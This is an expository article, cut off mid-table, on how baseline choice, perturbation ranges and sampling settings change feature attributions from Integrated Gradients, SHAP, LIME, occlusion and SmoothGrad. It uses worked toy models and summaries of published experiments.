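# How baselines, perturbation ranges and gradient sampling change attribution explanations

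## Which choices does an attribution depend on?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. The features may be the columns of a loan application, the words of a sentence or the pixels of a photograph. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, list medicine, finance, law and science among the fields where people use such explanations. The user has to choose a method and then several settings, and different settings can give different scores for the same prediction.

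### A model small enough to check by hand

Write $f$ for the model and $x$ for the input. Suppose a lender scores applicants with

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 5x_2 + 1,$$

where $x_1$ is monthly income in thousands and $x_2$ is years in the current job. An applicant with $x = (4, 2)$ gets 8 + 10 + 1 = 19 points. The natural attribution is weight times value: 8 points for income, 10 for the job.

The 8 and the 10 in that attribution are what this applicant gains over somebody with no income and no time in a job. The reference input in such a comparison is called the baseline, $x'$. Suppose the lender instead compares her with the average applicant, who has $x' = (3, 3)$ and scores 22. Income now gets 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 and the job gets 5 × (2 − 3) = −5. Her two years in the job, which contributed most before, now count against her, although both attributions are correct.

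Both lists satisfy completeness, which means their scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline (8 + 10 = 19 − 1, and 2 − 5 = 19 − 22). According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of −5, for example, means that the feature lowered the output by five points relative to the baseline. Without completeness, a reader may still rank the features but can't treat the scores as shares of the difference in output.

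### Six methods and their settings

Plain gradients are the simplest method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear scorer like the lender's, in which the size of a weight shows the importance of its pixel. An image classifier isn't linear, but close to any one image its class score is approximately linear, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes them all. For colour images, the paper takes absolute values and keeps the largest across the colour channels. The lender's gradient is (2, 5) for every applicant, which measures the effect of a small change in each feature but doesn't divide the 19 points between them. The method needs no baseline or sampling, but it can give an important feature a score near zero if the output has flattened out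 at the input, a problem known as gradient saturation.

Integrated Gradients (IG) adds a baseline to the gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the score of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two. The integral satisfies completeness exactly. A computer approximates it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, so more steps mean a smaller sampling interval. Sundararajan et al. found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they advise users to check that the scores add up as completeness requires. They usually use a black image as the baseline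 for vision models and an all-zero vector for text models. The user therefore chooses the baseline and the number of steps.

SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players. Add the features to the model one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average that change over all possible orders:

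$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Most models can't accept an input with missing features, so the user has to choose a removal rule, which defines $v(S)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, distinguishes three removal rules. The first fills in the absent features from a single baseline. The second fills them in from many reference inputs, called background data, and averages the outputs. The third averages only over values that the absent features plausibly take given the present ones. Filling in from background data can create off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data and make the model's output unreliable.

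For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to each feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which again gives the lender's (2, −5). (Their corollary gives the constant term as the model's intercept, here 1, but completeness requires the output at the mean, here 22. The two are equal only if the weighted means sum to zero.) The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so Lundberg and Lee also offer Kernel SHAP, which estimates the scores by weighted regression on a sample of subsets. The number of subsets to sample is then another setting to choose.

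LIME, described in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour near that input. It cuts the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). It then removes random parts, by deleting words or greying out superpixels, and runs the model on each altered copy. Each copy gets a weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, so the weight is 0.37 at distance $\sigma$ and below 0.02 at twice that distance. LIME fits a linear model with at most $K$ parts to the weighted copies and uses its coefficients as the attribution. The user chooses the parts, the fill for removed parts, the kernel width, $K$, the number of copies and the random seed.

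Occlusion covers part of an image and measures how the model's output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball stayed visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball". The settings are the patch's size, its fill and how far it moves at each step. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that fills the patch with random pixel values.

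SmoothGrad returns to the gradient and averages it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the derivative for a single pixel can fluctuate strongly between images that look identical to a person. They therefore add random noise to the image $n$ times, compute a gradient map $M$ each time, and take the mean:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

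The two settings are the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of noisy copies $n$. (The LIME paper also uses $\sigma$, but for its kernel width.) Neither setting changes the attribution for the lender's model, because the gradient is (2, 5) everywhere.

Patch size, noise level and kernel width all set the perturbation range, meaning how far a method alters the input or how much of it changes. The table sorts the settings by their effect.

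| Method | Settings that change what the scores mean | Settings that change only their accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | none |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline | number of steps |
| SHAP | background data, removal rule | number of sampled subsets, random seed |
| LIME | choice of parts, fill, kernel width, limit $K$ | number of altered copies, random seed |
| Occlusion | patch size, fill | step width of the patch |
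| SmoothGrad | noise level | number of noisy copies, random seed |

The table leaves out the choice of which model behaviour to analyse, because that choice applies to every row. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a large family of methods by this choice, along with how they remove features and how they summarise the effects. The behaviour could be the probability of the true class or the model's loss, and each needs its own attribution.

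### What more computing can fix

The two right-hand columns of the table refer to the estimand and the estimation error. The estimand is the attribution a method would return with unlimited samples. The baseline, removal rule and perturbation range determine the estimand. Estimation error is the difference between the estimand and the attribution the user gets, caused by too few or badly placed samples.

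A second small model, used by Sarpong and Commey, shows the difference. It is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $x = (1, 1)$, where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because only the second feature changes along the path. If the first case is computed with $m$ steps, using the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, each feature gets $(m+1)/2m$. With one step, each feature gets 1, so the total is 2, although completeness requires 1. The total is 1.05 with 20 steps and about 1.003 with 300. As the number of steps grows, the scores converge to (½, ½), the exact result for the baseline (0, 0), and not to the (0, 1) that the other baseline gives.

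In SmoothGrad, too, the variance of the noise determines the limit that the average approaches, as *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out. Averaging over more noisy copies brings the result closer to that limit but doesn't show whether the noise level was a good one.

Estimation error can be reduced by taking more samples until the scores stop changing. IG users can check for it with completeness, but this tests only the total, since errors in individual scores can cancel. Choosing between estimands means choosing which question to answer. The lender can't settle by computation whether to compare her applicant with nobody or with the average customer, and the completeness test doesn't help because both attributions pass it. She has to decide which comparison she wants. If several are defensible, she can compute them all and see whether her conclusion depends on the choice. An attribution's stability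 is how little it changes across such defensible choices.

It makes sense to reduce the estimation error before comparing baselines. If someone compares two baselines using five steps each, the difference between the results reflects both the choice of baseline and the estimation error, and they can't tell how much comes from the baselines.

A single setting can affect both the estimand and the estimation error. For example, a SHAP user might want to average over a whole training set but draw only 100 rows from it to save time. The training set is part of the estimand, and the random draw adds estimation error. Sarpong and Commey trace the distinction between estimand and estimator to Quantitative Input Influence, a framework that predates SHAP and separates the "influence query" from the estimator used to answer it.

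### Changes of input and changes of method

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, write an attribution as a function $A(f, x, \mathcal H)$ of the model $f$, the input $x$ and a set of settings (hyperparameters) $\mathcal H$. This notation helps distinguish several things that people call sensitivity. Sensitivity to settings is how much the attribution changes when $\mathcal H$ changes and the model and input stay fixed. The set $\mathcal H$ includes both LIME's random seed and the size of an occlusion patch, although only the patch size changes the estimand.

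Much of the literature on robust explanations varies the input $x$ instead. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) defines robustness as how much an explanation changes when the input changes, especially when the change is imperceptible. It also warns that papers use different names for the same property, so what one calls "robustness" another may call "stability" or even "fidelity". *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera et al., 2021) requires the attribution to stay roughly the same when a small change to the input doesn't affect the decision.

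An attribution can pass that test and still depend heavily on its baseline. In the lender's model, each score is weight times $(x_i - x'_i)$, so equal shifts in the input and the baseline change the score by the same amount. But robustness tests shift the input too little for anyone to notice, while two reasonable baselines for a photograph, such as a black image and an image of pure noise, differ in almost every pixel.

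Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline and are calculated exactly. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, IG assigns the whole output to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values split the output evenly, because changing either feature alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0. Neither a better baseline nor more samples would reconcile the two methods. Occlusion can differ in another way. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a fill of zero, covering either feature reduces the output to 0, so both score 1 and the total is twice what completeness allows.

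Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the methods' raw scores were not directly comparable, since LIME's are regression coefficients and SHAP's are Shapley values. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

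### Measuring the difference between two attributions

The common measures follow those habits. Consider two attributions for the same five features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution A | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Attribution B | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Spearman rank correlation compares the two orderings. Rank the features in each list, take the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature, and compute

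$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ features without ties. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. If the ranking goes by absolute size, A and B reach 0.7. If it goes by signed value, they reach only 0.4, so a reported correlation means little until one knows which ranking lies behind it. The measure also uses every feature, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes. In a photograph, thousands of unimportant pixels can dominate the result.

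Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores. For $k = 3$, these are features 1, 2 and 3 in A, and features 1, 2 and 4 in B. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set, here 2/4 = 0.5. Krishna and colleagues divide by $k$ instead, which gives 2/3 for the same pair, and call this measure feature agreement. Values from the two formulas aren't directly comparable, and both depend on $k$.

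Sign agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists with the same sign. Here it is 1/3, because only feature 1 qualifies; feature 2 supports the prediction in A but counts against it in B. This measure would detect the lender's problem, where a new baseline changed the attribution for two years in a job from positive to negative.

None of these measures accounts for the spatial layout of a saliency map. The structural similarity index (SSIM) does, because it compares two images window by window on brightness, contrast and local pattern. It equals 1 when the images are identical. Bansal and colleagues report it alongside Spearman correlation and a third measure based on the edges in the two maps. SSIM depends on how the maps were scaled. Smilkov and colleagues cap scores at the 99th percentile before drawing a map, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave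 the rest almost black. This capping may raise or lower the SSIM between two maps.

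## How does the baseline change Integrated Gradients?

An Integrated Gradients (IG) score is the feature's change from its baseline value, $x_i - x'_i$, multiplied by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The baseline affects both factors. The lender's model was linear, so its gradient was the same everywhere and only the first factor depended on the baseline. When features interact, the baseline value of one feature also affects the scores of the others.

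The simplest example is a product. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ be a shop's revenue, where $x_1$ is the price and $x_2$ the number of units sold. The shop sells 3 units at a price of 2, so its revenue is 6. The gradient with respect to price is the number of units, which changes evenly from its baseline value to 3, so its average is the midpoint. For a baseline $(a, b)$ the scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (2-a)\,\frac{3+b}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (3-b)\,\frac{2+a}{2}.$$

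Here are three baselines at which revenue is zero:

| Baseline | Meaning | Score for price | Score for units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | free and unsold | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | same price, unsold | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | higher price, unsold | −1.5 | 7.5 | 6 |

Depending on the baseline, the price accounts for half the revenue, none of it, or a loss of 1.5. As with the lender's two baselines, we can't use more steps or completeness to choose between them, since all three rows are exact and sum to 6. Requiring the baseline to have a neutral output doesn't help either, since all three have an output of 0. Every baseline of the form $(a, 0)$ has this output, and it gives the price a score of $3(2-a)/2$. For example, a baseline price of 10 gives −12 for the price and 18 for the units.

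*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule proposed by Izzo and colleagues, which places the baseline on the model's decision boundary, where a classifier is undecided. But a boundary usually contains many points, so the user still has to pick one.

### Features that match the baseline

A feature that equals its baseline value scores zero because the first factor is zero. So the price scores 0 under the baseline (2, 0), even though doubling the price would double revenue.

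In images, IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so pixels that match the baseline's colour get zero attribution. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a photograph of a killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the saliency map because the baseline is black. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour get zero attribution instead. Pixels that nearly match the baseline tend to get little attribution, because their gradient is multiplied by a small number.

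They also give a medical example, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient's record shows a value of 0. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives blood sugar a score of 0, although a level of 0 would be fatal and may be the reason the model predicts high risk.

Integrated Gradients is designed to give a score of zero to any feature at its baseline value. If the baseline stands for missing information, that feature is missing and shouldn't get any credit. But zero can also be a real measurement, and black can be the colour of the animal. In those cases, a score of zero means that the feature is no different from the baseline, but a reader can easily think the model didn't use it.

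The baseline also affects the second factor, the average gradient. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted a classifier's output along the line from a black image to a photograph. The output for the correct class rose early, while the photograph was still faint, and then levelled off, so most of the large gradients came from images close to the baseline. Changing the baseline changes these images, and so can change the scores even of pixels whose colour is far from the baseline colour.

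### What each baseline treats as absence

Every baseline contains an assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent. The table lists the usual choices for images.

| Baseline | What absence means | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black | no light | black parts score zero |
| White | a blank page | white parts score zero |
| Mean colour | the average colour of the data | parts of that colour score zero |
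| Maximum distance | the most different value each pixel can take | the baseline reveals much of the original image |
| Blurred copy | no fine detail | smooth areas get low scores |
| Uniform noise | any colour, all equally likely | pixels that match by chance score near zero |
| Gaussian noise around the image | a value near the true one | a new setting, the noise level |
| Training images | whatever else might have been there | slower to estimate |

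The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to the end of the colour range farthest from its actual value, so no pixel matches the baseline. But the result resembles a harsh negative of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that it contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly.

Tabular data poses different problems for choosing a baseline. In a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the value 0 is one of the categories, whereas a black pixel in an image may plausibly represent missing information. Blurring is also awkward because it mixes neighbouring features, and the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary. Haug and colleagues dealt with this by shuffling the columns 1,000 times and averaging the blurred baselines.

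The meaning of zero also depends on how the data is stored. Suppose the shop's database records the price as a difference from the list price of 3. The model adds the 3 back, so it computes $(u_1 + 3)u_2$ and predicts the same revenue as before. The same sale is now $(-1, 3)$. The all-zero baseline now gives (−1.5, 7.5) instead of (3, 3), because a price of zero now means the list price rather than a free product. Translating the old baseline into the new format, as $(-3, 0)$, restores (3, 3). Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues raised this problem in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2019), using constant shifts of the input that leave the predictions unchanged.

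Such shifts are routine because many pipelines standardise their inputs by subtracting the mean. For example, Šarčević and Frid's *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses a network to detect depression in brain recordings from 140 people, and standardises each electrode's channel when preparing the data. An all-zero baseline for such data is a flat signal at each channel's average level, which is different from having no recording.

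### Evidence from photographs, tables and a known system

Sturmfels and colleagues studied Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes with more than 80% accuracy. They used 500 steps and drew maps for four photographs under each baseline. The maps differ visibly between baselines, but they show absolute values, so readers can't tell whether a pixel's score changed sign. The shop example shows that signs can flip, but the article offers no evidence on how often this happens in photographs.

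They also ran a larger test on 1,000 correctly classified images. They ranked the pixels by their scores, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the mean or a blurred version, and recorded how quickly the output for the correct class fell. Baselines of training images and of uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble the replacement pixels. In a second test, they covered a box around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random maps, possibly because the main object is usually in the middle of the picture.

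Haug and colleagues ran a similar test on five tabular data sets with between 11 and 561 features, including data on credit-card fraud, spam and criminal reoffending. They applied IG to small neural networks with one hidden layer, and also tested three other methods that need a baseline. They then replaced the highest-scoring features with noise and measured the drop in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. No baseline was best in every case, but the constant, blurred, Gaussian and expectation (an average over training rows) baselines generally did well. The uniform noise and maximum distance baselines often did little or no better than random.

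The result for uniform noise is the opposite of the one for photographs. Haug and colleagues hypothesise that uniform noise produces rows unlike any real record, and that the maximum-distance baseline may be an outlier. Their preprocessing may explain why some baselines performed similarly. They standardised the continuous columns, so a constant baseline of zero is the average record, which is close to the expectation baseline. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well.

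These experiments are all limited because nobody knows the correct attribution for an image classifier or a spam filter. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* avoids this problem by using a system with known equations. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on Lorenz-63, three equations that are a standard example of chaos in weather research. The network forecasts the three variables a short time ahead from their current values, and its forecasts explain 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

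They then computed reference explanations directly from the equations, using one kind of reference for methods such as IG, where the user picks the baseline, and another for methods with a built-in baseline. Higgs and colleagues concluded that the two families of methods measure different things and don't approximate a single true explanation. They also found that the network's attributions could be furthest from the physical reference where its forecasts were best, so accurate forecasts don't guarantee realistic attributions.

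Lorenz-63 also shows why knowing the mechanism doesn't settle the baseline. One of its equations is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z,$$

which contains the same product as the shop's revenue. At $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, the product adds 6 to the rate of change of $z$. Dividing that 6 between $x$ and $y$ gives (3, 3), (0, 6) or (−1.5, 7.5), depending on the baseline, even for somebody who knows the equation exactly.

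### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is right, an obvious remedy is to use many. Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, replaces the baseline with a distribution $D$ of reference inputs:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

To estimate the score, we draw a reference from $D$ and a random point on the line between it and the input, compute the term in brackets, and average the results over many draws. The scores now sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the references.

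When attributions are averaged over training images as baselines, a black pixel can get a score because most of those images are not black at that position. In a linear model, however, a feature at its mean value scores zero instead, because the average of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ is the weight times the feature's distance from the mean.

We now have to choose $D$ instead of a baseline, and this choice also changes the attributions. In the shop example, weighting the three baselines in the first table equally gives (0.5, 5.5), while leaving out (3, 0) gives (1.5, 4.5). Both are proper averages, and both sum to 6.

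References can also be drawn from Gaussian noise centred on the input. In the lender's linear model, this noise raises an applicant's score as often as it lowers it, so the average reference scores the same as she does and every feature has an expected attribution of zero. The result is more informative for image classifiers, which aren't linear. Sturmfels and colleagues show that it closely resembles a version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the input. SmoothGrad evaluates the gradient at the noisy image and multiplies it by that whole image, whereas Expected Gradients samples points all along the line between the noisy image and the input and multiplies by the noise alone.

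Training data is the most natural choice for $D$, but the user still has to decide which data. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) reports that Bardhan and colleagues got more meaningful attributions in particle physics by averaging over background events than by using a zero baseline. That works because physicists want to know what distinguishes an event from the background. A bank could average over all applicants or over approved applicants only, and would get answers to two different questions.

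Expected Gradients needs more samples than IG to converge, because it has to cover a distribution of baselines as well as the path from each baseline to the input. It also still uses off-distribution inputs. For example, the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, which is unlike the images the model trained on.

### Starting from an undecided prediction

Another approach defines absence by the model's output. Tan argued in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2023) that "no information" should mean maximum entropy in the output, where a classifier with $C$ classes gives each class a probability of $1/C$. Martino and Tschiatschek build their method FRInGe on this idea. The algorithm starts at the photograph and changes it gradually until the classifier's output is as close to uniform as possible, so the user doesn't have to supply a baseline image.

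First, FRInGe plans how the prediction should change. Let $p$ be the predicted distribution for the photograph. The method takes square roots of the probabilities, which turns every distribution into a point on a sphere, and follows the shortest arc to the uniform distribution. The planned probability of class $c$ after a fraction $\alpha$ of the way is

$$p_c(\alpha) = \left[\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)\,\sqrt{p_c} + \sin(\alpha\theta)\,\sqrt{1/C}}{\sin\theta}\right]^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sum_c \sqrt{p_c/C}.$$

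With two classes at 90% and 10%, for example, the plan passes through about 72% and 28% at the halfway point.

Next, the algorithm searches for images that produce those predictions. At each step it solves for a change to the image that moves the prediction towards the next planned point, with limits on how much the prediction and the pixels may change. It also smooths the image, because the changes would otherwise look like speckle. Finally, it adds up the gradients along the route, as IG does along its line.

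More than one image can produce a uniform prediction, so the image reached depends on the route, which depends on the step limits and the smoothing. Martino and Tschiatschek found that their tuning score was most sensitive to the limit on pixel changes and the strength of the smoothing.

The algorithm may also stop short of its target, in which case the scores explain the difference between the photograph and the point where it stopped. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the final prediction was on average 2.4 nats from uniform, where complete certainty would be 6.9. That is about as undecided as an even split among 90 classes, when the target was an even split among 1,000. These runs did not use the limit on pixel changes, which tends to increase the gap.

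FRInGe was compared with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. Its clearest advantage was on a measure of how well the sizes of the scores match changes in the model's confidence as pixels are added. It had the highest average on this measure for five of the six classifiers, scoring 0.597 on ResNet-18 compared with 0.443 for IG. A method that integrates along a blurring path did better than FRInGe on the standard tests that add or remove pixels in order of importance. FRInGe took 55 seconds per image on ResNet-18, compared with 3 seconds for IG with 300 steps.

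The user can also choose a different target prediction, such as a tie between two classes. The scores would then explain, for example, why the model chose "wolf" over "husky" rather than why it chose "wolf" at all. Martino and Tschiatschek describe the target prediction as an explicit design choice. FRInGe therefore moves the choice from the input to the output, where "undecided" is easier to define than "absent", but it also adds settings that affect the endpoint.

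### Taking a different path

A third group of methods keeps the baseline but replaces the straight line. For any path $\gamma$ from baseline to input, the score is

$$A_i(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

and completeness holds for every such path. The shop shows how much freedom this leaves. Start at (0, 0) and raise the price to 2 before selling anything. Revenue stays at zero during the price change, so the 3 units then get all 6 points. Sell the 3 units for free first and raise the price afterwards, and the price gets all 6. The straight line gives (3, 3). Fixing the baseline therefore doesn't fix the attribution unless the path is fixed too.

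In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose a path that adds large structures before fine detail. They treat the difference between the photograph and the baseline as a matrix and split it into components with a singular value decomposition. Components with large singular values usually carry broad shapes, and those with small values carry texture and noise. The component with the $i$-th singular value, $\sigma_i$, starts to appear at $(1-\omega)(1-\sigma_i/\sigma_1)$ along the path and takes a further $\omega$ to reach full strength. The default $\omega$ is 0.4. With $\omega = 1$, all the components grow together and the method reduces to IG.

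This path also weakens the blind spot. Suppose the difference between a tiny image and its baseline has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). The last pixel matches the baseline, but the largest component alone moves it about 0.45 away from the baseline, and the smaller component later moves it back. Because the pixel changes along the path, it can receive a nonzero score.

Kim and colleagues tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18. They measured DiffID, which is higher when the model's confidence recovers quickly as high-scoring pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed.

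| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Guided IG is an earlier method whose path favours pixels with small gradients. The range for Spectral IG is less than a quarter of IG's, but most of the difference comes from IG's poor result with a black baseline. With a blurred baseline, the two methods are only 0.01 apart, so switching IG to a blurred baseline improves its result nearly as much as switching to Spectral IG's path.

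The range also measures variation in the DiffID scores, not in the maps. Two quite different maps can get the same score, so the table doesn't show that Spectral IG's attributions changed less. DiffID itself may favour certain baselines, but that is a separate problem about how to evaluate attributions.

The new path adds a setting, $\omega$. On photographs of pets, again with ResNet-18, raising $\omega$ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered DiffID from 0.521 to 0.363. That drop is slightly larger than IG's whole range in the table, although the data set is different. Results were fairly stable for $\omega$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method still assumes a fixed baseline, which may limit it where the right baseline is unclear.

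### Sharing out the change differently

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep both the baseline and the straight line, but change how the features share the credit. Let $\delta f_k$ be the change in output at step $k$ and $g_{i,k}$ the gradient for feature $i$ there. The score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_k \frac{\exp(g_{i,k}^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_{j,k}^2/\tau)}\;\delta f_k .$$

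At each step, features with large gradients get a larger share of the change. The temperature $\tau$ (3 by default) controls how unequal the shares are. "Stable" in the title refers mainly to stability under small changes in the input, but Myana and colleagues also tested twelve baselines.

The formula no longer contains $x_i - x'_i$, which changes what the scores mean. Applying it to the shop with $\tau = 3$ and very small steps gives:

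| Baseline | IG | Entropy-regularized IG |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (4.1, 1.9) |
| (2, 0) | (0, 6) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (3, 0) | (−1.5, 7.5) | (1.4, 4.6) |

The score for price varies less than in IG, but the ranking of the two features still reverses between the first two baselines. In the second row, the price gets 2.5 points even though it doesn't change. In the third row, lowering the price from 3 to 2 reduces revenue, yet the price gets a positive score. No feature can get a negative score there, because revenue rises all along that line and every share is positive.

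Even a feature that the model ignores gets a share, because $\exp(0) = 1$. As $\tau$ grows, the shares become equal and each feature in the shop gets 3 points for any baseline with zero revenue. The attribution then depends very little on the baseline, but it gives no information about how price and units affect revenue. Myana and colleagues note that attributions at high temperatures no longer distinguish informative features from uninformative ones.

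The baseline test used two image classifiers, ResNet101 and EVA-02. The constant baselines, which included black, white, random colours and channel averages, gave similar results on most measures. Scores on the tests that add or remove pixels stayed within 0.7% of the group's average on EVA-02 and within 4% on ResNet101. But on ResNet101, attributions were about a hundred times less stable under small input changes with a random colour baseline than with a black one.

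The effect of noise baselines depended on the model. The test measured how well each map overlapped with the object's outline, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing black with Gaussian noise reduced the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, but only from 0.162 to 0.158 on ResNet101. Uniform noise reduced it by 31% on EVA-02 but gave the best result of the twelve baselines on ResNet101.

The test didn't include ordinary IG, so it can't show whether the new method depends less on the baseline than IG does. As with FRInGe and Spectral IG, the people who proposed the method also ran the comparison.

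### Is baseline dependence a defect?

Much of this work treats sensitivity to the baseline as a flaw. Martino and Tschiatschek list baseline selection among the design choices to which IG is too sensitive, and Kim and colleagues count a smaller range across baselines as greater robustness. The argument is that the model and the input are fixed, so an explanation of the prediction shouldn't depend on an analyst's preferences. People can also abuse the choice of baseline. The shop's pricing manager could choose (0, 0) and claim half the revenue, while the sales manager could choose (2, 0) and claim all of it.

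The opposing view is that the question is incomplete until someone specifies the baseline. "Why is revenue 6 and not 0?" has several answers because revenue can be 0 in several ways. If the price is the same in the baseline, it explains none of the difference. A method that gave the same scores for every baseline would ignore this. Higgs and colleagues' conclusion from Lorenz-63 is consistent with this view, since the methods there answered different questions even with the true equations available.

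The second view is right about what IG computes, but its practical value depends on whether the problem supplies a baseline or the analyst has to choose one. The shop may have a budget with a planned price and planned sales, and a hospital may have reference values for healthy patients. In such cases the baseline carries information, and a different baseline should give different scores. A photograph has no such reference, and people use black mostly by convention. Many readers take the map to show where the model "looked", but it shows a comparison with a black image, so the dependence on the baseline is a real problem for them.

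Attributions can also differ because a baseline fails, rather than because it changes the question being answered. A baseline can fail by sending the model through inputs on which its output is unreliable. That may have happened with the uniform noise and maximum distance baselines in the tabular data that Haug and colleagues studied. If so, those attributions are flawed and shouldn't be treated as answers to a different question.

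A small range across baselines is therefore weak evidence for a method. Testing changes whose correct effect is known would be better. For example, the scores should stay the same if we store the price as a difference from the list price and convert the baseline to match, but they should change if we move the baseline from a free product to one at the current price.

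## How do background data and the removal rule change SHAP values?

SHAP has no path to integrate along. It averages over the orders in which features can join the model, and with two features there are only two orders. The Shapley formula then shortens to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

The bracketed terms are the effects of feature 1 when it joins first and when it joins last. Game theory fixes everything in the equation except $v(S)$, which depends on the removal rule. The table gives the formula for $v(S)$ under each of the three rules, where $x_S$ stands for the values of the present features, $\bar S$ for the absent features and $D$ for the background data.

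| Removal rule | $v(S)$ | Values of the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ | copied from the baseline |
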